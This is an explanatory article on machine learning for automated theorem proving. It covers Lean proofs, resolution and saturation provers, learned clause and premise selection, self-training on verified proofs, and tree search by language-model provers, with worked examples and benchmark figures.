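# Machine learning for automated theorem proving, and whether provers can improve themselves

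## What is a formal proof, and why is it hard for a machine to find one?

In automated theorem proving, a computer searches for mathematical proofs that another program can check. The field began in the 1950s, and for decades its programs relied on hand-designed rules and heuristics. Researchers now train machine learning models to guide the search, and large language models, which learn to predict text, write whole proofs. Because a program can check each proof, researchers can train a model further on its own correct proofs. Some researchers therefore hope that a prover could keep improving with little further human help.

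An ordinary mathematical proof is a prose argument that skips steps its readers can fill in, and those readers decide whether it convinces them. A formal proof is written in an exact logical language so that a program can check every step. Each inference must rest on a definition, an earlier theorem or one of a short list of axioms. Twentieth-century logicians showed that most conventional methods of proof, and perhaps all, reduce to such a list, as the introductory tutorial for Lean explains. Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which people or programs write formal proofs and have them checked.

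### A three-line proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof. *Introduzione alla formalizzazione della matematica in Lean* (Tanimoto, 2025) teaches the same argument with different names.

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop)
    (h1 : P) (h2 : P → Q) (h3 : Q → R) : R := by
  apply h3
  apply h2
  exact h1
```

Everything before `by` is the statement. P, Q and R stand for any three propositions, such as "n is a multiple of 8", "n is a multiple of 4" and "n is even". The labels h1, h2 and h3 name the assumptions that P holds, that P implies Q, and that Q implies R. The R after the last colon is what the theorem claims.

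The three lines after `by` are tactics. A tactic is a command that turns one proof state into another. A proof state consists of the goals still to be proved and the assumptions available for proving them. In this proof, the three assumptions stay the same and only the goal changes.

| Goal before | Tactic | Goal after |
|---|---|---|
| R | `apply h3` | Q |
| Q | `apply h2` | P |
| P | `exact h1` | none: the proof is complete |

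The proof works backward from the goal, R. Q implies R by h3, so it is enough to prove Q. P implies Q by h2, so it is enough to prove P, which is the assumption h1.

One tactic can leave several goals. In an example from *Tactics*, a chapter of the same Lean tutorial, the goal is `p ∧ q ∧ p`, where ∧ means "and". The tactic `apply And.intro` splits it into two goals, `p` and `q ∧ p`, and each needs its own proof. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a formal proof as a tree whose nodes are proof states and whose edges are tactics.

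A tactic can also succeed but leave a goal that can't be proved. If the goal is 2 + 3 = 5, the tactic `generalize 3 = x` replaces 3 with an arbitrary number x. Lean accepts the step and leaves the goal 2 + x = 5, which has no proof. Lean doesn't report that the new goal is unprovable, so a search program can waste a great deal of time trying to prove it.

### Checking and finding

Lean's tactics build a proof term, an expression that records the whole argument. For the theorem above, the term is `h3 (h2 h1)`, which applies h2 to h1 to get a proof of Q, then applies h3 to that proof to get a proof of R. The kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs, then checks the term. Lean's reference manual describes checking such terms as the minimal kernel's only job. A bug in a tactic should therefore cause, at worst, a confusing error message rather than an incorrect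 proof, according to Lean's *Tactic Proofs*. Rocq, another proof assistant, also separates tactics from the kernel. Its manual uses the name "de Bruijn criterion" for the principle that the code users must trust should stay small, however complex the rest of the system becomes.

A model can be unreliable and still prove theorems, because the kernel checks its proofs. If the model proposes a thousand wrong proofs and one right one, the kernel rejects the wrong ones and the theorem is proved. Kernels can have bugs too, but rarely do.

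Checking a proof is usually quick, since every step is written down and the kernel only has to apply fixed rules. Finding a proof means deciding what the steps should be. Automated theorem provers, such as E and Vampire, search for proofs without human help. The classical ones use first-order logic, which can express "for every object" and "there is an object" but cannot generalize in the same way over properties or functions. Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar were first built to check proofs, and most of them use more expressive logics. People supplied the ideas, which often took a lot of work. Li and colleagues note that landmark formal proofs of the four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture took several PhD-years of labor.

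The two kinds overlap. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool sends a goal, with a selection of known facts, to outside automated provers and then tries to rebuild their proof inside Isabelle. This step is important because automated provers are designed mainly for speed and power, often with weaker guarantees of correctness.

Programs have searched for proofs since 1956, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the Logic Theorist, which used heuristics that imitated human problem solving. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*. In 1965 John Alan Robinson published resolution, a rule of inference designed for machines, and for some decades the logical approach largely displaced the imitation of human thought. Its most famous success came on October 10, 1996, when EQP, a prover from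 Argonne National Laboratory, settled the Robbins problem. The problem was whether three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Alfred Tarski and his students had studied it without success. Steven Winker had shown by hand that it was enough to derive a certain simpler condition, and EQP derived that condition in about 8 days of computing, according to *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996). So that no one had to trust EQP, McCune used its proof to guide a second prover, Otter, to a fully detailed version, which a very simple program then checked.

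### Resolution, and searches that never end

A resolution prover argues by contradiction. It adds the denial of the desired conclusion to the assumptions and looks for an inconsistency. First it rewrites everything as clauses, a clause being a set of alternatives joined by "or". The theorem `chain` becomes four clauses:

1. P
2. not P, or Q
3. not Q, or R
4. not R (the denial of the conclusion)

The resolution rule takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, removes that pair, and joins what is left. From "A or B" and "not B, or C" it gives "A or C". Clauses 3 and 4 resolve to "not Q". Resolving "not Q" with clause 2 gives "not P", and resolving "not P" with clause 1 gives the empty clause, which cannot be true because it has no alternatives left. The assumptions therefore contradict "not R", so R follows. The search goes through Q and then P, in the same order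 as the Lean proof.

First-order clauses also contain variables, so the prover must find substitutions that make two expressions match, a process called unification. Earlier programs substituted concrete terms first and looked for contradictions afterward. Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* gives a pair of clauses that resolution refutes in one step, while the older method would have to work through an infeasibly large set of substitutions.

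Robinson also proved that the rule is complete. If a set of clauses is contradictory, repeated resolution will reach the empty clause after finitely many steps. There is no matching guarantee for clauses that are consistent, and Robinson showed why with two facts about counting. Write N(x) for "x is a number" and s(x) for "the number after x". The clauses are:

- N(0)
- not N(x), or N(s(x))

A prover might be asked to show that some object b is a number, which does not follow from these clauses because they give no information about b. The prover adds the denial, "not N(b)", and looks for a contradiction. Setting x to 0 gives N(s(0)), from which it derives N(s(s(0))), and so on without end. None of these clauses contradicts "not N(b)", so the search never stops. This could not happen without variables and functions, because a finite stock of statements yields only finitely many clauses.

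Anyone can see that this run is pointless. Robinson's purity principle lets a program detect this too, by deleting any clause with a part that no other clause can resolve against. But no collection of such rules can cover every case. Alonzo Church had proved that no algorithm can decide whether every first-order statement is valid, so every correct proof procedure runs forever on some inputs. If a program has run for a week without a result, the conjecture may be false, or it may be true and need another day to prove.

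True statements can also be hard to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) gives a small example, which is to prove that something is an H, given that every object is an F or a G, every F is an H, and every G is an H. Resolving every available pair of clauses, level by level, takes 17 inferences from 4 starting clauses, and six of those inferences derive the same fact. A strategy that always resolves against the newest clause needs only 4 inferences. The article notes that research problems can require derivations with hundreds of thousands of steps, where such a wasteful search would fail.

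### How fast the search grows

Suppose a prover has 20 plausible tactics to choose from at each proof state, and the proof is 10 steps long. There are 20^10, or about 10^13, possible sequences. A computer that tried a thousand complete sequences every second would need about 325 years to try them all. If a guide ranks the tactics and always places the right one in its top two, there are only 2^10, or 1,024, sequences to try, and the same computer finishes in about a second.

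A real search can be smaller than this suggests, because many sequences fail early, different orders of steps reach the same state, and most theorems have more than one proof. But 20 choices is a low estimate. A chess program picks from a finite list of legal moves, whereas `apply` can take any expression that fits the goal. For example, to prove that some x satisfies x + 2 = 8, a prover has to supply a value for x.

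Any guide is sometimes wrong. If the right tactic is in its top two 90% of the time, independently at each step, the search keeps all ten right tactics in a ten-step proof with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. Keeping the top four would make losing the right tactic less likely, but it raises the number of sequences from 1,024 to about a million. Long proofs are a harder problem. Even with two choices per step, a 40-step proof has about 10^12 sequences. If someone can identify the right halfway point and prove it as a separate lemma, the two 20-step halves have only about 2 million sequences between them. This is why later systems put so much effort into planning a proof before writing it.

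### Where learning comes in

Provers have always needed some way to choose what to try, and for most of the field's history people wrote the rules for choosing. In *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning*, Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues (2024) list decisions such as which known facts to use, which inference to try next, what to substitute for a variable and how to divide up a problem. These choices generally affect how long a prover takes, while its logical rules keep the result correct. A trained model can therefore make them even though it may choose badly. They also observe that better heuristics are getting harder to design by hand as problems become more complex and varied, while libraries of formal proofs give a model plenty of correct examples to learn from.

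Two kinds of learned guide are common in the field. A policy proposes the next proof step, or a whole proof. At the start of `chain`, a good policy would put nearly all its probability on `apply h3`. A value function, or critic, estimates how promising a proof state is. It should give a high score to a state where the goal P is already among the assumptions, and a score near zero to the hopeless 2 + x = 5. A search program can use the policy to choose which branches to open and the value function to choose which open branch to extend next.

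Premise selection means choosing, from a large library, the few known facts likely to help prove a given statement. Li and colleagues reproduce a Lean proof that every whole number above zero has only one factorization into primes. The proof needs a lemma from Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics in Lean, which states that if two lists of primes have the same product, one list is a rearrangement of the other. A prover that starts with that lemma has far less to search for.

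Autoformalization is machine translation of ordinary mathematics into formal statements and proofs. The sentence "there are infinitely many primes" might become `∀ n : Nat, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p`, which means that for every n there is a p that is larger than n and prime. This statement is faithful because it has the same meaning as the informal theorem. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Solvers to Research* that a translation can pass Lean's checks, and even have a proof, while changing the meaning of its source. If the formula about primes had "or" in place of "and", p = n + 1 would satisfy it for every n, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof that has nothing to do with primes.

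## How does machine learning guide classical automated provers?

The strongest provers for first-order logic, such as E and Vampire, work by saturation. They derive consequences from the problem's clauses until they reach the empty clause or run out of time. A proof uses only a small part of these consequences, and Vampire can generate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds, as Suda (2025) notes in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*. Researchers therefore train models to choose which facts the prover starts from and which clauses it works on first.

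### The given-clause loop

A saturation prover keeps its clauses in two sets. The active set is empty at first, and the passive set holds the clauses of the problem. The prover then repeats four steps until it derives the empty clause:

1. Select one clause from the passive set. This is the given clause.
2. Move it to the active set.
3. Make every inference that combines the given clause with active clauses.
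4. Simplify the results, discard redundant ones and add the rest to the passive set.

A learned model can choose the premises or the prover's settings before the loop starts, and the given clause at step 1. Step 3 follows fixed logical rules and doesn't use the model.

Here is the loop on the four clauses of the theorem `chain`, with plain resolution and a prover that always selects the oldest clause.

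| | Given clause | New clauses | Passive set afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | none | not P or Q; not Q or R; not R |
| 2 | not P or Q | Q | not Q or R; not R; Q |
| 3 | not Q or R | not P or R | not R; Q; not P or R |
| 4 | not R | not Q | Q; not P or R; not Q |
| 5 | Q | R | not P or R; not Q; R |
| 6 | not P or R | not P | not Q; R; not P |
| 7 | not Q | the empty clause | |

The sixth selection was unnecessary. A prover that selected short clauses first would have taken "not Q" or R at that point and finished one selection earlier. Age and weight (the number of symbols in a clause) are the two standard criteria, and provers usually alternate between them in a fixed ratio. In a real problem, an unnecessary selection can delay the proof by more than one turn, because its consequences join the passive set and may be selected before useful clauses.

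### Choosing the premises

A large library contains tens of thousands of facts, far too many for a prover to start from. Two early filters, MePo and SInE, select relevant facts without machine learning. They first pick facts that share the conjecture's rarer symbols, then repeatedly add facts related to those already picked until the set is large enough.

Learned premise selection uses past proofs instead. The Mizar Proof Advisor, from 2003, used naive Bayes, which estimates how often proofs use each fact and how often each symbol appears in the theorems proved with that fact. For a new conjecture, the model multiplies each fact's overall frequency by the estimates for the conjecture's symbols, as if the symbols occurred independently, and ranks the facts by the product. A nearest-neighbor model finds the proved theorems most similar to the conjecture and recommends the facts used in their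 proofs.

How similar two statements are depends on how their features are weighted. Blaauwbroek and colleagues describe a weighting borrowed from text search, in which a feature that appears in n of N statements gets the weight log(N/n). In a library of 50,000 statements, an equals sign that appears in half of them has a weight of about 0.7, while a topological term that appears in 50 has a weight of about 6.9. Two statements that share the topological term therefore count as much more alike than two that share only the equals sign. This weighting considerably improved the best nearest-neighbor predictors.

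When formulas are compared by counting symbols, a long formula and its negation look almost identical. MaLARea, a system that alternates between proving and learning which premises to use, addressed this by testing formulas in small finite models. When a problem seemed to have too few premises, MaLARea searched for a countermodel, a structure in which the premises hold and the conjecture fails. It then described every formula partly by the models in which it is true, and its performance improved considerably. Learning did not always win, however. In an early large-theory contest at CASC, the annual competition for automated provers, MaLARea solved 52 of 150 problems and a system built on SInE solved 88, according to results published by TPTP, a library of test problems for provers.

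Neural networks removed the need to design features by hand. A tree network computes a vector for a formula from the vectors of its parts, but it needs a learned function for each symbol, and the same symbol name may mean something different in another problem. Graph networks can ignore names and infer a symbol's role from how it connects to the rest of the problem. One such design loses some structure, because it gives f(a, b, a) and f(b, a, b) the same encoding.

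The most practical use of premise selection is in Isabelle's Sledgehammer, which dates from 2004. Sledgehammer translates the user's goal and the selected facts into a logic that outside provers accept, and runs several of them. If one succeeds, its proof narrows the selection to a few facts that were enough, and Isabelle's own methods try to prove the goal again from those. MePo was Sledgehammer's first premise selector, and later work added learned ones. CoqHammer does the same for Rocq, formerly named Coq.

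This arrangement favors fast provers. According to TPTP, in the Sledgehammer division of CASC in 2025, Vampire 5.0 solved 434 of 1,000 problems with an average time of about two seconds, and E solved 429 with an average of about three. E also solved 36 problems that no other entrant did, which is a good reason to run several provers on one goal.

### Learning to score clauses

ENIGMA, a guidance system for E, learns clause selection from finished proofs. Its first version described a clause by counting short paths through its syntax tree. The clause plus(X, 0) = X, for example, contains the path from "=" to "plus" to a variable. That version recommended the same clauses whatever the prover was trying to prove. The second version added features of the conjecture, which were needed for the varied problems in the Mizar library. A later version replaced each symbol's name with its number of arguments,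 so "plus" became a two-argument function. The developers meant this as a crude baseline for comparison with graph networks, but it worked surprisingly well.

The training labels come from comparing a run with its proof. In the table above, the final proof uses six of the seven selected clauses. ENIGMA would take those six as positive examples and "not P or R" as the only negative one. It pools examples from the whole run. Suda instead trained a network for Vampire on each selection separately, comparing the proof clauses in the passive set at that moment with the other clauses in the set. This gives many more negative examples, since most clauses that a prover generates are never selected.

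Take the sixth selection, when the passive set held "not P or R", R and "not Q". The network gives each clause a score, and the scores turn into probabilities by the formula

probability of C = e^score(C) / (sum of e^score(D) over all waiting clauses D).

Suppose an untrained network scores the three clauses as follows. The finished proof uses "not Q", so training raises the probability of that clause. The table shows two gradient steps of size 1, applied directly to the scores.

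| Clause | First score | Probability | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not P or R | 2 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| R | 1 | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| not Q | 0 | 9% | 30% | 55% |

Training a real network changes its weights rather than the scores directly, so clauses that resemble "not Q" in other problems also get higher scores. The example also shows a flaw in the labels. R would have finished the proof just as quickly, but it is labeled a negative example because this proof did not use it.

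Guidance has to be fast, because a prover that spends ten times as long evaluating each clause processes far fewer of them. Suda's design runs a slow graph network only once, on the original problem, and small networks then use its output to score each new clause. Even so, guidance took up about a third of the computation. Vampire needed on average 5.5 times fewer clause selections on problems that it could solve both with and without guidance. Under a limit of about ten seconds per problem, the best model solved 20% more unseen TPTP problems than Vampire's default strategy. A further model, trained with a longer limit on the whole first-order library, solved 130 problems that no system had solved when TPTP last rated them. For 49 of those, TPTP had no record of any earlier solution.

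Suda's network never changes its score for a clause during a run, so it cannot follow a plan such as "first derive this kind of lemma, then use it". Human-designed heuristics mostly don't depend on the state of the search either, and Suda took this as a sign that planning does not suit current saturation provers.

### Proving and learning in turn on the Mizar library

Each new proof is also a training example, so a guided prover can supply its own data. The largest early test used 57,880 problems from the library of the Mizar proof assistant. Each problem came with the facts the human proof needed, so the experiment tested clause selection but not premise selection. E, running one strategy for ten seconds per problem, solved 14,933. Researchers trained ENIGMA on those proofs, ran the guided prover on all the problems, trained again on the larger set of proofs, and kept repeating these steps.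 Urban (2024) gives the counts for each round in *Some Combinations of Machine Learning and Theorem Proving*.

| Model | Solved with the model alone | Solved with the model and E's own heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16,574 | 20,366 |
| Second | 21,564 | 22,839 |
| Third | 22,413 | 23,467 |
| Fourth | 22,910 | 23,753 |
| Fourth, larger | 24,159 | 24,701 |
| Fourth, largest | 25,100 | 25,397 |

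The final figure is 70% higher than the starting one, with the same time limit. The first model on its own solved 4,364 problems that E had missed but failed on 2,723 that E could solve. By the end, the combined system failed on only 183 of those E could solve. Gains from successive rounds on a fixed set of problems shrank quickly, from 2,473 problems to 628 and then 286 in the right-hand column. Larger models brought the next substantial increase.

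By July 2021, after many more rounds and with longer time limits, the total had reached 43,414, or 75% of the collection. The later Mizar 60 evaluation separated choosing premises from finding a proof. The systems proved about 75% of the theorems when they were given the facts from the human proof, and about 60% when they had to choose from everything earlier in the library. They therefore still proved roughly a fifth fewer theorems when they had to choose the premises themselves. Developers of language-model provers later adopted a similar loop, called expert iteration.

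### Proof as a one-person game

Tableau provers build one partial proof and backtrack when it fails, rather than accumulating clauses. leanCoP, a very compact prover of this kind, could start `chain` from the goal "not R". An extension step connects the goal to a clause that contains its opposite, here "not Q or R", and the rest of that clause, "not Q", becomes the new goal. Two more extensions lead through "not P" to P and complete the proof. A reduction step closes a goal that contradicts something earlier on its own branch. In *Towards Finding Longer Proofs*, Zombori, Csiszárik and colleagues describe this search as a one-person game that the prover wins by finding a proof.

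rlCoP applies reinforcement learning to this game. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. From the current position the system explores possible continuations, with a policy to suggest moves and a value function to judge positions. It spends most of its effort on the continuations that look best. After a batch of problems, it trains both models on what the search found and starts again.

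The approach is a natural fit, but the provers it started from were weak. Connect++, a tableau prover with leanCoP's calculus and no learned guidance, solved 102 of the 500 first-order theorems at CASC in 2025, while Vampire 5.0 solved 455. Learned guidance would have to more than quadruple such a prover's score to match Vampire's. Suda observed in 2025 that substantial improvements over the best provers had so far come from supervised learning, as in ENIGMA, not from reinforcement learning.

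### Can search find long proofs?

Zombori and colleagues argue that search-based provers will stay limited to relatively short proofs. Even a good guide only slows the exponential growth of the search, so the search must fail beyond some depth unless a special-purpose heuristic makes it unnecessary. They propose that a prover learn the pattern of a known proof and reproduce it for related problems with hardly any search.

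Their system, FLoP, does this in leanCoP's calculus. It earns a reward only when it completes a proof, which almost never happens by chance when the proof is long. Training therefore begins near the end of a known proof and gradually moves the starting point back toward the beginning. On arithmetic problems whose proofs run to hundreds or thousands of steps, FLoP learned from a single training problem and solved many related ones in a few attempts. When numbers were written in binary, it did better than Vampire, E, leanCoP and rlCoP. In a simpler notation, only one hand-optimized prover beat it, by running a portfolio of strategies. A prover that relied on tree search did much worse without it.

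These results support the claim that a prover can use a learned pattern to find some long proofs that search fails to find. But unlike most long proofs in mathematics, the arithmetic proofs are long because they repeat the same few steps, and a person who had seen one could write out the others.

There is also some evidence against the limit itself. Urban shows a 359-step proof of a Mizar theorem that an automated prover found in about four minutes. Saturation can find proofs this long because each clause it derives remains available to every later step, and one run pursues many possible proofs at once instead of searching through complete sequences. If one selection in 20 were useful, a proof that needed 359 selected clauses would take about 7,200 selections, which is well within a prover's reach. But the useful fraction tends to fall as the passive set grows. The exponential argument therefore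 applies more directly to tableau provers than to saturation provers, for which the limit depends on how well the guide keeps selecting useful clauses during a long run.

### Learned guidance in 2025 and 2026

In the most thorough recent test, *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) trained a separate model for each of four problem collections. They ran 25 rounds of proving and learning on each collection, with about 12 seconds per problem.

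| Collection | Default Vampire | Guided Vampire | Problems | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP (training problems) | 8,511 | 10,864 | 15,500 | 28% |
| Mizar (unseen) | 1,543 | 3,101 | 5,000 | 101% |
| Isabelle (unseen) | 2,178 | 2,715 | 5,000 | 25% |
| Coq (unseen) | 399 | 772 | 5,000 | 93% |

As each model improved on its own collection, it got worse on the others, until it did worse there than Vampire with no guidance. The model trained on TPTP helped on Mizar problems only until the researchers removed the 1,840 TPTP problems that came from Mizar from its training set. They suspect that the networks adapt mostly to the way each collection translates its problems into first-order logic and learn less about how to find proofs, though a close look at individual problems has not settled the matter. A single model trained on all four collections for 17 days reached at least 95% of each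 specialist's performance, so the network was large enough for all four, and the specialists had lacked varied data. What a prover learns from its own proofs may apply mainly to similar problems, which matters for any plan to let one improve on its own.

In another experiment, they removed the ordering rules that modern provers use to forbid most inferences. Vampire's score on TPTP fell from 55.3% to 40.4%. A trained guide more than made up for the loss, raising the score to 61.3% without the rules. Vampire's default strategy, which keeps the rules, reached 70.3% with a guide.

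Guidance adds less to a prover that already runs many different strategies in turn, which is how people normally use Vampire. Chvalovský and colleagues spent 20 days searching for good strategies with and without neural guidance. A schedule that combined both kinds of strategy solved 4.1% more problems in total than one without guidance, and 12.2% more within about the first 12 seconds. The early gain matters more for a hammer, because its user is waiting for a result.

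At the latest CASC, held in Lisbon on July 27, 2026, Vampire won every division for the second year running, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). The rules allow learning but forbid entrants to store information about individual problems. Several of the entrants' descriptions in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026) mention trained components. Drodi, written by an amateur programmer, selects clauses with a generalized form of ENIGMA. iProver learns which settings to combine into a schedule. A revived version of Prover9 uses a small decision tree to order 96 strategies. Its developers expected it to solve about a third more problems than the 2009 version but to stay well behind the leaders.

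Classical provers remain useful alongside language models because they are fast and thorough and need little computing power. The networks that guide Vampire have about 250,000 parameters and run on an ordinary processor, whereas language models commonly have billions. A language model writing an Isabelle proof can call Sledgehammer to prove a small step, as a person would. Classical provers are also strong in equational algebra, where a proof may be a long chain of substitutions that follows no familiar idea.

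The Equational Theories Project, a collaboration to determine which algebraic laws imply which others, used classical automated provers on these problems. Janota (2025) tested Vampire on the project's implications in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*. A draft account of the project in *ATPs usage*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, reports that Prover9 solved some problems that Vampire did not, at least with the settings the participants tried. One proof took Prover9 several hours at first and 0.2 seconds with better settings.

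## How does a language model search for a proof step by step?

In a classical prover, fixed logical rules generate the possible steps, and a learned model only ranks them. A language model can write the next step itself, including expressions that appear nowhere in the problem. For example, to prove 3 + 2 = 5 using the rule that A = C whenever A = B and B = C, a prover has to supply a B. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) discuss a proof in which B is 4 + 1, a choice that a mechanical procedure could hardly discover.

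Their prover, GPT-f, introduced the method that most search-based language-model provers have followed, according to *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024). It repeats four steps:

1. The search procedure picks an open proof state from those it has reached so far.
2. The language model receives that state as text and writes several candidate tactics.
3. The proof assistant runs each candidate, which fails, closes the goal or leads to a new state.
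4. The search procedure adds the new states to its tree.

The loop ends when some sequence of tactics leaves no goals, or when the budget runs out. The model doesn't have to predict what a tactic will do, because the proof assistant returns the actual result.

GPT-f worked in Metamath, a proof system whose only rule is substitution. Each Metamath step consists of a known theorem and the expressions to substitute into it, so the steps are much smaller than Lean tactics. The largest version in the main experiments had 774 million parameters and generated 32 candidate steps for each goal. With up to 128 goals per search and four searches per theorem, it could generate as many as 16,384 candidates for a single theorem. Evaluating one model on about 1,000 theorems took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

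In its final test, with longer searches and 32 attempts per theorem, GPT-f proved 56.22% of the theorems held back from training. The best earlier system had proved 21.16%. Pretraining accounted for much of the gain. In a smaller test, a model trained only on formal proofs solved 31.58% of theorems, while one first trained on web text, code and mathematical papers solved 42.56%. GPT-f also found 23 proofs shorter than the ones in Metamath's main library, and they were added to the library.

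### Best-first search

GPT-f chose the next state by best-first search, which always expands the open state with the highest score. The score comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the tactics leading there. If tactics t₁ to t_L lead from the theorem to state s, then

score(s) = (log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_L)) / L^α

GPT-f used the plain sum (α = 0). Each additional tactic adds a negative number to the sum, so the search tends to favor shallow states over deep ones. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) countered this by dividing the sum by the path length raised to the power α, with α between 0 and 1.

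A longer version of the theorem `chain` shows the difference. The assumptions are h1 : P, h2 : P → Q, h3 : Q → R and h4 : R → S, and the goal is S. Suppose the model gives `apply h4` a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.2 to `by_contra h`, which assumes that S is false and makes a contradiction the new goal. With either score, the search follows `apply h4` with `apply h3` (probability 0.6) and then `apply h2` (0.5). If all other candidates fail, two open states remain.

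| Open goal | Tactics so far | Product of probabilities | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a contradiction from "not S" | `by_contra h` | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| P | `apply h4`, `apply h3`, `apply h2` | 0.18 | −1.71 | −0.99 |

With the plain sum, the search switches to the proof by contradiction, although the other state needs only `exact h1`. With α = 0.5, it stays on the longer path and finishes the proof. But a high α can keep the search on an unproductive path. At α = 1, the score is an average per step, so a long run of confident but useless rewriting still scores well at any depth.

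BFS-Prover, a model with 7 billion parameters, solved 70.83% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics. It used α = 0.5 and up to 2,048 searches per problem, or about 2.5 million candidate tactics. Pooling searches with α set to 0, 0.5 and 1 raised the result to 72.95%, because different settings solved different problems. Increasing the number of searches alone, from 64 to 2,048, added only about six percentage points, or 1.2 points for each doubling.

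### When one tactic opens several goals

Tree search is best known from game-playing programs, but a proof tree has a different structure. For each goal, a prover needs only one tactic that works, and must then close every goal that the tactic opens. Researchers call this an AND-OR tree. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of proving n + k ≤ m + k from n ≤ m by induction on k. The tactic `induction k` opens two goals, one for k = 0 and one for the step from k to k + 1, and the prover must close both.

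A game program could treat the choice of goal as an opponent's move, but it would then concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies. This is dangerous in a proof because a neglected goal may look easy but be impossible to prove. A bad tactic can also be more harmful than a weak move in chess, because it can leave a goal that has no proof, while a chess player can often recover.

Separating the goals lets the search work on them in parallel, spend more time on the hard ones and reuse a proof when the same goal turns up elsewhere. But some goals have to stay together. Applying transitivity to 2 ≤ 5 gives the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, where ?m is a number that the prover has yet to choose. Choosing 7 makes the first goal true and the second false, so the prover cannot treat them as separate problems.

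### Monte Carlo tree search

Best-first search never revises a state's score. Monte Carlo tree search, which rlCoP used in a tableau prover, updates its estimates as it explores. Each round has three phases: the search selects promising tactics down to unexplored goals, expands those goals with the language model, and passes the resulting values back up the tree. In HyperTree Proof Search, one of the two selection rules picks the tactic t with the highest value of

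Q(t) + c × P(t) × √N / (1 + N(t))

Q(t) is the average value that earlier visits to t returned, and P(t) is the probability the language model assigns to t. N(t) counts the visits to t, N counts the visits to all tactics at that goal, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. In the following example, c is 1 and N is 9.

| Tactic | P | Visits | Q | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
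| A | 0.6 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.40 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.60 |

The search selects B, although the model ranked A higher. If this visit returns a value of 0, B's average drops to 0.15 and its score to 0.36. A's score is then 0.41, so the search goes back to A.

HyperTree Proof Search adapts the method to proofs by selecting a whole partial proof instead of a single path. It picks a tactic for the theorem, then a tactic for each goal the first one creates, and continues until it reaches unexplored goals. Proving all of those would complete a proof. A critic estimates the probability that each unexplored goal is provable, and the value of a tactic is the product of the values of its goals. If the base case of an induction has a value of 0.9 and the induction step has a value of 0.1, the induction tactic has a value of 0.09. Multiplying the values is a simplification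 because it assumes that the goals' chances of being provable are independent.

On held-out Metamath theorems, a model trained only on human proofs solved 61.2% with this search in 32 attempts. After training on its own searches as well, it solved 72.4%. In Lean, one version solved 38.9% of the miniF2F test problems after 230 GPU-days of training, and the best version solved 41.0% after 1,360 GPU-days. A Lean version of GPT-f had solved 36.6% after 2,000 GPU-days.

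Lample and colleagues also built a small environment for proving identities and inequalities with simple rewriting rules. The search found proofs of 82 and 117 steps there, which is long for a method that Zombori and colleagues expected to stay limited to short proofs. But the steps were small, and a single Lean tactic can often replace many such steps.

### How critics learn

A policy can learn by imitating the tactics in finished proofs. The right training data for a critic is less obvious, because nobody knows the true value of most states. Polu and Sutskever labeled every goal in a search by whether the search eventually proved it, and trained GPT-f to predict the label. After two rounds of training on its own searches, the 700-million-parameter model proved 47.21% of validation theorems with this critic, compared with 43.15% for a version that trained on its new proofs but had no critic.

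These labels are too pessimistic, because a search may run out of time before it proves a provable goal. Lample and colleagues therefore gave proved goals a target of 1 and goals where every tactic failed a target of 0. For goals in between, the target was the average value that the search had computed. In the rewriting environment, the prover solved 78.1% of a set of identities with a critic trained on these targets, compared with 65.6% with no critic and 63.1% with a critic trained to count every unproved goal as 0. On the Metamath test theorems, the two kinds of critic did equally well, and the prover solved about five percentage points more with either one than with none.

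Two provers released in late 2026 train their critics to predict how much of the proof remains. This is easy to compute for a finished proof, since each state is a known number of steps from the end. The method avoids guessing labels for unproved goals, but it trains the critic only on states that led to a proof, with no examples of hopeless ones.

It is unclear how much a critic adds once the policy is strong. BFS-Prover had no critic, but it beat two best-first provers with critics, which had solved 65.9% and 68.4% of miniF2F. Xin and colleagues point out that consulting a critic at every state roughly doubles the number of model calls. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the critic's contribution directly on Reaper-1, an open prover that uses Monte Carlo tree search over AND-OR trees. When they replaced all the critic's predictions with zero, Reaper-1 solved 193 of the 244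 miniF2F problems instead of 195, and its proofs became about one step longer. But the policy had already trained on proofs found with the critic's help, so this test measures only what the critic adds during the final search.

### Looking up library facts

Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) collected 217,776 Mathlib tactics for *LeanDojo*, and 59% of them name at least one fact from the library. A model that receives only the proof state must produce these names from what it learned in training, which fails when a proof needs a fact that no training proof used. Yang and colleagues' prover, ReProver, looks facts up in the library instead.

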